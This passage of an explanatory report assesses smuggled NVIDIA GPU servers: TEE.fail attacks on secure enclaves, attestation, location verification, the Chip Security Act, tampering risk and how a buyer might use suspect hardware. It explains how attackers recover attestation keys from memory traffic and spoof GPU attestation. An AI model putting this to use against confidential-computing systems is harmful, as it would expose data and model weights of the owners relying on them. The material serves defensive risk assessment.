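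| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 memory | Under $1,000 | Recovered attestation keys; defeated GPU attestation |

TEE.fail is the most relevant attack here because it works against DDR5, the memory typically used in servers built around the H100 and later GPUs. SecurityWeek reports that the two earlier attacks worked only against DDR4. According to CyberInsider, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix carried out TEE.fail with a homemade logic analyser built partly from second-hand components.

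The interposer sees only encrypted data, but the encryption is deterministic: writing the same value to the same address always produces the same ciphertext. Intel (2025) explains that an attacker can use this to build a dictionary that translates ciphertext back into the original data, if the data takes only a few possible values. Some of the numbers that a processor handles while it makes a signature are like this. The signature scheme combines a private key *d* with a one-time secret *k*:

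s = k⁻¹(h + rd) mod n,

where h is the hash of the message, r and s are the signature, and n is a public constant. Anyone who learns *k* from the memory traffic can rearrange this to get the private key:

d = (sk − h)r⁻¹ mod n.

*New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* describes how attackers could make a customer believe that a GPU was protecting their work when the work was running unprotected. With Intel's attestation key, the attackers could make an unprotected computer look protected. They also needed a GPU report, which they got from a GPU they were running themselves. NVIDIA doesn't bind a report to the virtual machine using the GPU, so the customer couldn't tell that the report came from somewhere else.

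The attackers never extracted a key from the GPU, and the report they borrowed was genuine. A receiver that controls the host and only wants to know what firmware its own GPUs are running can still rely on such reports. It should run the check with the server disconnected from every network, so that nobody can supply a report from a GPU elsewhere, and then carry the signed evidence to another computer for verification. If the server has eight GPUs, they should produce eight different identifiers.

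Intel replied that it still considers physical attacks like TEE.fail out of scope. SC Media reported that neither Intel nor AMD intended to issue a fix. *EnclaveX*, from June 2026, still relies on both companies' features for its protection.

### Why the exclusion matters after a gap in custody

In a guarded data centre, an operator can reasonably rule out physical attacks. TEE.fail requires control of the operating system's kernel and access to the memory slots, and an outsider would struggle to get either. But the people who had a server in a repackaging warehouse could have opened the case and installed any operating system. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) quotes a description of TEE.fail as a three-minute attack. The preparation would take much longer, but the 57 undocumented days in the history of the German company's servers could have allowed time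 for it.

An attacker could also have removed the interposer before the servers reached Germany. The inspection would then find nothing, but the attacker would still have a copy of the processor's attestation key and could use it until Intel or AMD stopped accepting it.

The stolen key would do little harm if the company ran only its own work on its own premises, because it wouldn't be relying on attestation to protect it from the operator. If it planned to rent out the servers and promise confidentiality, it should consider fitting new host processors from an authorised seller. These cost far less than the GPUs, and their keys couldn't have been stolen during the gap in custody.

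Renters are in a weaker position. They use attestation because they don't trust the operator, but the operator has the kind of physical access that Intel and AMD exclude from their threat models. If the hardware was diverted, the operator may also have bought it from smugglers. A valid report is still better than none, but renters also need an independent reason to trust the people with access to the machine.

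### Asking NVIDIA for a verdict

NVIDIA's list of attestation results includes nothing about a GPU's owner or location, so a diverted GPU should pass if its certificates are valid. NVIDIA could prevent this by revoking the certificates. The results include a field for the reason a certificate was revoked, but the list doesn't mention diversion as a reason. NVIDIA could also refuse service to the account that requests attestation.

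A receiver can send the evidence to NVIDIA's remote service or check it with a local program, which normally still contacts NVIDIA for reference values and revocation status. NVIDIA's *Authentication Key Generation* describes a key, available through an NVIDIA account, that works for all of these services. An advance notice from NVIDIA said the services would start to require keys on 15 August 2025, but also said that requests without keys would be rate-limited, so occasional requests without an account may still work.

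NVIDIA says in its *Introduction* to the remote attestation service that it collects the requester's IP address and the certificates that uniquely identify the GPU. If NVIDIA compared these with its sales records, it could notice that an attestation request for a GPU sold to a customer in Malaysia came from Shenzhen. The GPU's holder could hide the IP address by sending the evidence through another country, but could not hide the GPU's identity.

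Checking locally reveals less, because a request for reference values needs to specify only a firmware or driver version. But the revocation check identifies the GPU. NVIDIA's *API Documentation* shows that the request contains an identifier for the certificate. A holder with enough skill could download the reference values elsewhere, verify NVIDIA's signatures offline and skip the revocation check. The result would still show whether the firmware was genuine, but not whether NVIDIA had revoked the GPU's certificate.

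Using another company's verifier doesn't remove the dependence on NVIDIA either. Intel's attestation service forwards the GPU's evidence to NVIDIA and returns no result if NVIDIA's service is unavailable. NVIDIA offers a version of its service, called Trust Outpost, for sites without an internet connection, but access requires an agreement with NVIDIA, according to the company's *Customer-Managed Attestation*.

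The terms also pose a problem for a buyer who knows the hardware was smuggled. NVIDIA's (2025) cloud agreement requires customers to obey US export rules and lets the company suspend access and report activities to the authorities. Separate terms (NVIDIA, 2025) limit the free version to internal testing, development and research. This probably covers a receiver's inspection, but not a rental business that checks its GPUs before every job.

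The German company has less to fear from a request because it has already written to BIS, but its lawyer should still see the terms before it sends the first request. If the company had something it hadn't yet disclosed, NVIDIA could report it to an agency first, and the company could lose its credit for voluntary disclosure. A buyer who knows that the hardware was smuggled has a strong reason never to ask. A renter should treat an operator's refusal to provide a fresh attestation report as a warning sign, although the operator may just have older GPUs or not have set up the feature.

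### Checking where a GPU is

Attestation doesn't reveal a GPU's location by itself, but the same kind of signed answer can help to establish it. A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark, sends the GPU a nonce and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, and the message has to go there and back, so a round trip of *t* milliseconds means that the GPU is at most

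d = 100 × t kilometres

away. If a landmark in Singapore gets a signed reply in 8 milliseconds, the GPU is within 800 km. It could be in Kuala Lumpur, but not in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 km away and couldn't reply in less than 26 milliseconds.

A slow reply proves much less than a fast one, because congestion or an indirect cable route can delay a reply from a nearby GPU. The time the GPU takes to sign also has to be predictable. If the verifier allows 10 milliseconds for signing and the GPU needs only 2, the GPU could be 800 km further away than calculated. The landmark also needs a separate reply from every GPU, or an operator could keep one GPU on site to reply for all of them.

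Reuters reported in December 2025 that NVIDIA had built software that could indicate which country a GPU was in, partly from the delay in its communication with NVIDIA's servers. The company planned to offer the software first for Blackwell GPUs and described it as optional. A data centre could use it to show a regulator that its GPUs hadn't moved. It won't catch many smugglers while it remains optional, since they can choose not to install it.

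### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would require some form of location verification. Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the House version in May 2025, and Senator Tom Cotton sponsored a Senate version. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended text on 26 March 2026. The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* records the vote as 42–0, while Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports a voice vote and links the bill's new urgency to the indictment a week earlier. In mid-July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office, cited multiple sources as saying that a broad amendment to the Senate's annual defence bill would include the Chip Security Act. The Act had not become law at that point.

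Successive texts differ on what the law would require:

- The Senate version, as PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act* summarises it, would give exporters 180 days to equip chips with location verification. They would have to tell the Commerce Department if a chip was diverted, tampered with or found in the wrong place.
- The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), from July of that year, would accept several methods, including timed replies to a landmark server, periodic audits on site, and certificates from a US-headquartered company that keeps secure control of the chips.
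- An amendment text of August 2025 from the House Rules Committee (2025) would give the Commerce Department one year to require location verification for chips before anyone exports or re-exports them, or transfers them within a foreign country. The technology would have to be feasible when the law took effect.

If the law accepted audits alone, smugglers could satisfy it with dummy servers, as prosecutors allege happened in the Super Micro case. A dummy server can carry any serial number but can't sign a nonce. If a landmark had tested each of Company-1's GPUs every week, those in the first shipments to China would have repeatedly failed to answer long before the August 2025 audit.

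Such a record would also help later receivers if the manufacturer shared it. It would show when each GPU last responded from its declared site, which would narrow the period when someone could have removed it. For the German company, a single dated response might place the servers in Malaysia on day 40, or contradict the broker's letter.

Supporters also make a commercial argument for location verification. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, says that without it BIS has to choose between broad restrictions and large-scale smuggling. Proponents claim the bill would make sales to countries like Malaysia and Indonesia safe, according to *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*, a June 2026 report on an industry letter backing the bill. BIS has since introduced a licence requirement for both countries, so the argument now matters more to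 companies that sell there.

Other industry groups worry that the requirement would hurt American sales abroad. Foreign buyers would have to accept that an American company, and perhaps the US government through it, could check where their computers were. This is unwelcome to customers in China, where officials already suspect that American chips contain backdoors. The texts described here would require verification and reports, not a way to switch GPUs off remotely. But a manufacturer could in practice disable a data centre without such a switch by making updates or attestation verdicts conditional on a GPU's location. The Senate version also provides for stronger secondary protections later, and buyers can't know yet what those would be.

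Location checks also create security risks. GPUs that have to respond to a landmark need a connection to the outside world, but hardware with an uncertain past is safest on an isolated network. The software that responds may also need deep access to the server, so a flaw in it would give intruders another way in. Both problems seem manageable, for example with a narrow gateway that passes only signed location messages. The concern about control is harder to solve through engineering, because some owners don't trust the people who would receive the location data.

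Location checks would probably expose large diversions earlier than audits have. They would be less useful to a receiver whose GPUs are already in the wrong country. A successful check would show that the hardware had moved, but not what happened to it on the way.

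## How likely tampering is and what the hardware may be used for

After these checks, the German company still doesn't know what happened to its servers during the 57 undocumented days. It has to estimate how likely it is that somebody altered them in a way the checks missed, and then decide what they may run. It can't use them at all unless it may lawfully hold them and BIS has given permission.

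### Who had the chance, and what they wanted

| Who | Possible motive | Opportunity | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broker | Money, which tampering rarely brings | Days or weeks | Usually little |
| Warehouse worker | A bribe | Hours, sometimes with the boards exposed | Enough to fit a part that someone else prepared |
| Repairer | Hiding a poor repair | Days, with the GPU on a bench | High |
| Earlier operator | Keeping access for later | Weeks, with administrator rights | Moderate to high |
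| Law enforcement | Finding out where the goods go | A seized shipment, or one that an informant reported | Enough for a tracker |
| Intelligence service | Stealing models, data or military research | Any shipment it learns about in time | High |

Brokers make money by delivering working servers. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* reports that sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for an eight-GPU H200 server by the end of October 2026, roughly three times the price a year earlier. A broker with margins like that has little reason to risk the trade by spying on customers. A dishonest broker would do better to sell worn GPUs as new, which makes money immediately and requires no engineering.

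If the German company paid $100,000 less per server than an authorised seller would have charged, its lawyer should also ask the broker why it sold at a discount in Germany when buyers in China were paying so much more. The reason may be innocent, since getting goods into China is risky and BIS's new rule may have stranded these servers in Malaysia. But a Chinese customer may also have turned them down, possibly because it found something wrong with them.

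Warehouse workers have no obvious motive to tamper with hardware, but someone else could pay them to do it. The group chat in the Gatekeeper case had 20 to 30 members, and an outsider who wanted sixteen altered network cards installed would have needed help from only one member. Repairers have the skill to tamper but little reason to do so against a customer. They are more likely to do harm by accident, such as by installing old firmware with a known flaw.

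The person who ran the German company's test server for 46 days probably wanted to earn money from it. That use may still be the most likely source of a compromise, because malware on the operator's network could have reached the servers without anyone targeting their next owner.

Investigators mostly want to know where the goods are going, and a tracker is enough for that. They may also hold hardware for a long time. Fortune (2026) reports that the US government is seeking forfeiture of the 50 H200s it stopped in the Florida case. If officials sold such GPUs, the buyer would at least know who had held them since the seizure.

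An intelligence service is the only party with both a clear reason to spy and the means to do it well, but it would have trouble choosing its target. When the NSA intercepted servers and routers on their way to customers, it knew whose network they would end up in, but smugglers hide the real customer. Whoever had access to the German company's servers in Malaysia probably didn't know they would go to Germany. To reach a particular target, a service would need an informant inside the smuggling network. Otherwise it would have to alter whole batches and wait to see where they appeared, which costs more and makes discovery more likely.

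### Reasons to worry

Smuggling gives strangers a great deal of unobserved access to the hardware. Tom's Hardware reports that in some schemes uncovered by US authorities, people removed GPUs from servers after an inspection. Nobody independent was watching, and whoever refitted the GPUs also had time to tamper with the hardware.

Some buyers and suspected users are also institutions that an American intelligence service would presumably want to spy on. C4ADS, a US nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, examined procurement contracts from Chinese universities and research institutions and found at least 56 restricted American AI chips in them, worth about $1.7 million (*AI Chips Fact Sheet*, 2026). It says the buyers' academic status obscured ties to intelligence and military bodies. Regional resellers with no established licence to sell NVIDIA products often handled the sales. Fortune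 also describes a suspected user whose supercomputers support simulations of nuclear explosions.

Cost is a limited deterrent to tampering. A skilled person has to prepare altered firmware for a Supermicro BMC, for example, only once, and copying it then costs almost nothing. Buyers of smuggled servers are also unusually safe targets for spies, because a university that finds something odd in one can't ask NVIDIA about it without revealing how it got the server.

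This argument applies mostly to buyers in China. The German company is a less obvious target for an American intelligence service, but it could still receive tampered servers intended for a Chinese customer.

### Reasons for calm

An attacker who wants a particular company's model usually has better options than tampering with a server and hoping that smugglers deliver it to that company. The attacker could target the company directly through stolen passwords, a bribed employee or a BMC exposed to the internet. Tampering also risks revealing the attacker's method if someone finds the implant, which is more likely when resellers search diverted servers for trackers.

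Stealing a model's weights (the numbers learned in training that make up the model) also takes more than access, because the attacker has to send them out. Sending one terabyte of weights over a hidden connection at one megabit per second would take about 93 days. At a gigabit per second, it would take a little over two hours, but anyone monitoring the network would have a good chance of noticing. An attacker could easily send a small secret, such as a password, at either speed.

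None of the prosecutions or press investigations discussed so far includes a confirmed case of a spying device or malicious firmware hidden in a smuggled AI server, but prosecutors and reporters had little reason to look for one.

The chance that a typical smuggled server has been deliberately tampered with is plausibly below 1%, but that is a guess. Nobody has the data to rule out a figure ten times higher or a hundred times lower.

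### How much the lack of findings shows

Before the public hears about an altered server, somebody has to inspect it, find the alteration and publish. Suppose, to invent some rates, that owners inspect 5% of smuggled servers thoroughly, that a thorough inspection catches 20% of alterations, and that 5% of those who find one publish it. The chance that any one altered server leads to a public report is then

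0.05 × 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.0005,

or 1 in 2,000. If *n* altered servers exist, the chance that nobody has reported any of them is (1 − 0.0005)ⁿ.

| Altered servers in existence | Chance of no public report |
|---|---|
| 100 | 95% |
| 1,000 | 61% |
| 10,000 | 0.7% |

The lack of reported tampering is good evidence against tampering on a huge scale, but almost no evidence against tampering aimed at a hundred chosen targets. For comparison, Grunewald and Fist's middle estimate of 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024 would fill 17,500 eight-GPU servers.

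The publication rate could well be below 5%. A Chinese company that disclosed an implant would have to admit to owning the server, a reseller that disclosed one would lose customers, and an intelligence service that found one would probably prefer to study the device or feed it false information.

NVIDIA's statements on smuggling are a reason for caution about treating a lack of tampering reports as evidence that none occurred. In December 2025, according to Asia Times, the company said it had seen no evidence of large-scale smuggling. A year later its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He denied that NVIDIA had broken export rules and blamed a supply chain too complicated to track. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges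 Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) quotes him as placing the problem with "our customers' customers' customer". If the manufacturer can't follow its products that far, it is unlikely to know what people did to them.

### The dispute over the H20

The Chinese government might gain from publishing evidence of an American backdoor, a hidden way into a system. On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned NVIDIA over the H20, a less powerful chip made for the Chinese market. The US government had restricted H20 sales in April and had just agreed to let them resume.

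TRT World's *China summons Nvidia over 'backdoor security risks' in H20 chips* (2025) quotes the Chinese regulator's statement. The statement refers to US lawmakers who wanted tracking in exported chips, and claims that American AI experts had revealed that NVIDIA already had mature technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely. The regulator told NVIDIA to explain the risks and hand over supporting documents. The quoted passages don't name the experts or describe an examination of a chip. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) notes that a summons isn't normally a penalty under Chinese law.

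NVIDIA denied the claim that evening, telling a Chinese newspaper that its chips had no backdoors and gave nobody a way to access or control them remotely. Its chief security officer, David Reber Jr., then published a blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. He argued that a hardwired kill switch would be a permanent flaw that hackers could also exploit, and cited the Clipper Chip of 1993, an American encryption chip with built-in government access, in which researchers found serious weaknesses. He distinguished such a switch from optional software that the user controls, such as diagnostics and monitoring. These are good reasons for a manufacturer not to want a backdoor, but an outsider can't use them to check whether there is one.

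Windows Central cites reports that Chinese officials then pressed AI companies to avoid the H20. In December 2025, when NVIDIA announced its optional monitoring software, Asia Times reported that some observers thought Beijing cared less about tracking than about whether anyone could independently verify NVIDIA's promise that there was no kill switch. One Chinese writer, Jin Mei, said NVIDIA's assurances weren't enough.

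On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA said it would require some AI data centres outside the United States to run a tool that verifies their chips' location and identity, according to The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* (2026). A location check isn't a kill switch, and customers know the tool is there. But Reber's 2025 defence relied partly on customers' freedom to leave such software out, which some no longer have.

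The backdoor claim remains unproven. The regulator cited unnamed experts and proposals in Congress. NVIDIA denies the claim but has a commercial interest in doing so.

### Built in at the factory or added on the way

Chinese officials feared that someone might tamper with Nvidia's H200 chips or introduce hidden vulnerabilities while they were on US soil, according to Reuters' sources. TechRepublic's *US Approves Nvidia H200 Sales to China, But Shipments Remain Stalled* explains that the chips have to pass through US territory so that the US government can collect its share of the revenue. A third-party laboratory also has to confirm their technical capabilities before shipment, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US gives green light to Nvidia H200 chip exports to China* (2026). This route probably has much better paperwork than any smuggler's, but the Chinese officials don't trust one of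 the custodians.

A buyer needs to know which of the two is the concern, because they call for different checks:

| | Feature built in at the factory | Change made in transit |
|---|---|---|
| Units affected | Probably every unit of the model, however the buyer got it | Only units that somebody intercepted |
| Comparison with a trusted unit | Finds nothing, since both have it | May reveal the change |
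| Attestation | Passes if NVIDIA signed the firmware | Should fail for altered GPU firmware; doesn't cover an added device |
| Custody record | Makes no difference | Shows when it could have happened |
| Remedy | Another manufacturer, or isolation | New parts, or isolation |

Buying a licensed H200 instead of a smuggled one doesn't protect against a factory backdoor, because the licensed one would have it too. The gap in the German company's records matters only for the risk that someone altered the hardware in transit.

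China's import policy isn't good evidence that its officials have found either kind of tampering. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese customs told to block H200 imports, report claims* cites a January 2026 Reuters report that the government had told customs agents to keep H200s out. By August, ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 of them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. About 600,000 more were waiting in Hong Kong in November. CNA attributes the delays to Beijing's wish to depend less on American technology, which would be reason enough even if no chip had been tampered with.

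The restrictions may have made custody worse. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese companies reportedly considering sourcing H200 chips from the black market* describes firms weighing smuggled H200s against weaker domestic chips, and CNA's sources say that small quantities have arrived through intermediaries. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) warns that people in China can also redirect licensed chips after import and hide the beneficiaries behind shell companies. An H200 that left NVIDIA under a valid licence may then reach its user with a history as doubtful as that of the German company's servers.

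### Four ways to treat the hardware

| Choice | Suitable work | Model weights | Data | Results | Neighbouring machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse it | None on this hardware; secret models and patient records go elsewhere | No risk | No risk | No risk | No risk |
| Isolate it | Public data, openly available models, teaching, software tests | Nothing secret to steal | Nothing secret to steal | May be wrong | Low, if files leaving it are safe |
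| Rebuild it around the old baseboard | Commercial work whose loss would hurt but not ruin the owner | Reduced risk | Reduced risk | GPUs could still corrupt them | Reduced risk |
| Use it normally | Work and networks with little to lose, or servers whose gap somebody has closed | Full risk | Full risk | Full risk | Full risk |

#### Refusing it

The company should not use the servers for anything whose theft would be ruinous. But it can't return them to the broker without BIS's permission, and it may struggle to get its money back. A buyer that becomes suspicious before paying is in a much better position, and should not complete the purchase unless it has low-value work for the servers and permission to use them.

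#### Isolating it

An isolated server has no route to the internet or to the owner's other computers, including through the BMC's separate network port. Staff bring in data and programs on media that they never plug into anything else afterwards. They use passwords that work nowhere else, and the drives stay in the room until somebody destroys them.

Disconnecting the network cables doesn't stop a device that has its own radio, such as a cellular tracker, from transmitting. If the company thought such a device was likely, it could put the servers in a shielded room. That would be excessive if the servers held only public data, since a thief would get only what anyone can download.

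Wrong answers are a bigger concern. Altered firmware, or a badly repaired GPU, could change results without stealing anything. The owner can repeat a random sample of jobs on a trusted machine. If the server corrupts a share *f* of its jobs, the chance that repeating *k* of them catches at least one is about

1 − (1 − f)ᵏ.

If the fraction of corrupted jobs, *f*, is 1%, repeating 300 jobs and comparing the results gives a 95% chance of catching at least one corrupted job. The comparison has to allow for small discrepancies, because even GPUs that haven't been tampered with can differ in the last few decimal places. The method doesn't work well against an attacker who corrupts one particular job, or for a long training run that costs too much to repeat. A model trained on suspect hardware could also contain hidden behaviour that ordinary tests miss, so the owner shouldn't put it in charge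 of anything important.

The owner also has to move results out of the room. Plain text and tables are fairly safe, but some common formats for saved models can run code on the computer that opens them. The owner should allow only model formats that store just numbers, and convert anything more complicated on an expendable machine.

#### Rebuilding it from trusted parts

The company could also buy a compatible new server without GPUs from an authorised seller and install the old baseboard in it. Only the baseboard and its GPUs would then have the undocumented gap in their history.

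An H200 baseboard has no outside network connection of its own, so altered firmware on it would have to send any stolen data through the new server. The new server's processors can restrict which parts of their memory the GPUs may read, and the owner can monitor the new network cards. None of this protects the models and data inside the GPUs while they run. A successful attestation helps protect them, but it doesn't cover every chip on the baseboard.

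Rebuilding also reduces the saving. If the new parts cost $50,000 per server (a rough assumption), they use up half of what the German company saves. The seller may refuse to supply a server without GPUs, or to support the combination. BIS's permission also has to cover the rebuild.

#### Using it normally

In normal use, the servers join the same networks as the company's other equipment. An altered BMC could then attack nearby BMCs, which may share its passwords and flaws. The damage could extend beyond what the suspect servers run, since an attacker could use a machine holding public data to reach one holding secret weights.

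Normal use can still be reasonable for a small research group whose machines all hold public data, or if the missing history is found and verified. To verify that history, the German company would need more than proof of where the crates were, because it already knows that somebody was running at least one of the servers.

### What a renter can ask

Renters should ask for evidence that the provider can't easily invent:

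- Who sold the servers to the provider, and will the manufacturer confirm this to the renter directly?
- Will each GPU answer a fresh attestation request that includes a random number chosen by the renter?
- How does the provider check and rewrite the BMC's firmware between customers?
- Does the provider run NVIDIA's location and identity checks, and will it show the results?
- Where are the machines, and may an auditor of the renter's choice visit?
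- What happens to the renter's data if the authorities seize the servers or the data centre closes?

The location checks use NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence software, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. If NVIDIA requires a provider outside the United States to use the software, the provider should be able to answer questions about it, but a good answer shows only where the GPUs are now. NVIDIA doesn't automatically receive location data from every customer that uses the software, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, so the renter shouldn't assume that NVIDIA is tracking the GPUs.

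A partnership with NVIDIA is only slightly reassuring. The Wire China found that Shengda, the logistics firm in the Gatekeeper case, claimed to be a certified NVIDIA partner, but NVIDIA's own list did not support the claim. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that rents out computing power, did have a cloud partnership with NVIDIA, and American and Singaporean authorities are now investigating whether it diverted chips to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Huang told senators that NVIDIA had found no proof of diversion. The Korea Times reports that NVIDIA stopped selling to the company after inspectors could not carry out some checks on shipments.

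Renters can also lose data if a provider shuts down. In April 2026, Megaspeed's landlord in Malaysia ended its contract and gave 68.4 megawatts of data-centre capacity to someone else, according to Tom's Hardware. A customer whose only copy of a model was on Megaspeed's machines there could have lost it without any hacking. Renters should keep copies elsewhere and encrypt stored data with keys the provider doesn't hold.

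Under the US rule of November 2026, overseas data centres that serve customers in China and certain other countries have to identify their end users. A provider that rents out hundreds of GPUs without asking who the customer is may have asked just as little about its suppliers.

### Where the purchase breaks even

At $100,000 per server, the German company saves $1.6 million on sixteen. Suppose it wants to run a secret model on them, and would lose $500 million if somebody stole the weights. If every undetected compromise led to theft, the saving would cover the expected loss only while the chance of an undetected compromise stayed below

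$1.6 million / $500 million = 0.32%.

Checks allow a higher starting risk. Let *V* be the saving, *L* the loss, *p* the chance of compromise before any checks and *d* the share of compromises that the checks catch. The purchase breaks even when

p = V / ((1 − d) × L).

If checks catch 80% of tampering, the tolerable chance of tampering is 1.6 / (0.2 × 500), or 1.6%. This ignores the cost of the checks and assumes the company gets its money back if it finds tampering.

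The 80% detection rate is probably too high for the attackers who matter most. Someone capable of stealing a $500 million model would avoid the changes that inspectors usually find. If the checks catch only 20% of that attacker's changes, the tolerable chance of tampering falls to 0.4%. The limit also applies to the whole lot, because one compromised server is enough to leak a model that all sixteen hold. If each server's risk were independent, it would have to stay below about 0.1% to keep the lot under 1.6%.

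A buyer who has already paid and can't get a refund would have to pay full price again to replace the servers, say $6.4 million. Using that figure instead of the saving raises the break-even point from 1.6% to 6.4%. This makes it tempting to use servers that the buyer would have rejected before paying, which is a good reason to set the limit in advance.

With the $1.6 million saving and the 80% detection rate, the loss at stake makes an enormous difference:

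| Loss if the attack succeeds | Highest tolerable chance of compromise before checks |
|---|---|
| $1 million | Any |
| $10 million | 80% |
| $50 million | 16% |
| $500 million | 1.6% |
| $5 billion | 0.16% |

If reasonable people's estimates of *p* range from 0.1% to 10%, they would all accept the servers for work worth less than $80 million and all reject them for work worth more than $8 billion. They would disagree about work between those values, such as the $500 million model, and no available evidence would settle the disagreement.

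The company can estimate the loss from stolen weights much more accurately than the probability, *p*. An estimate of the loss could easily be wrong by a factor of three, but estimates of *p* differ by a factor of a hundred. The loss is mostly the business that competitors could take with a stolen copy, plus whatever harm misuse might cause. It doesn't include the cost of training the model again, because the company still has its own copy of the weights.

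The company can also choose what to put at risk. If it keeps the secret model on its existing machines and moves public-data work to the sixteen servers, it still gets useful computing from the purchase and doesn't have to decide whether *p* is 0.1% or 10%. Running the secret model on the sixteen servers would risk a loss of more than 300 times the saving, which might bankrupt the company, so it should want much better odds than break-even.

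The German company also has evidence that a typical buyer lacks. A stranger ran at least one server during the gap in custody, and 512 bytes in the kernel of one BMC differ from the manufacturer's version. Unless the manufacturer can explain that difference, 1% is far too low an estimate for this lot. The company should leave the server with that BMC unplugged for investigators. If the other fifteen pass their checks and BIS agrees, it can run them in isolation on public data.
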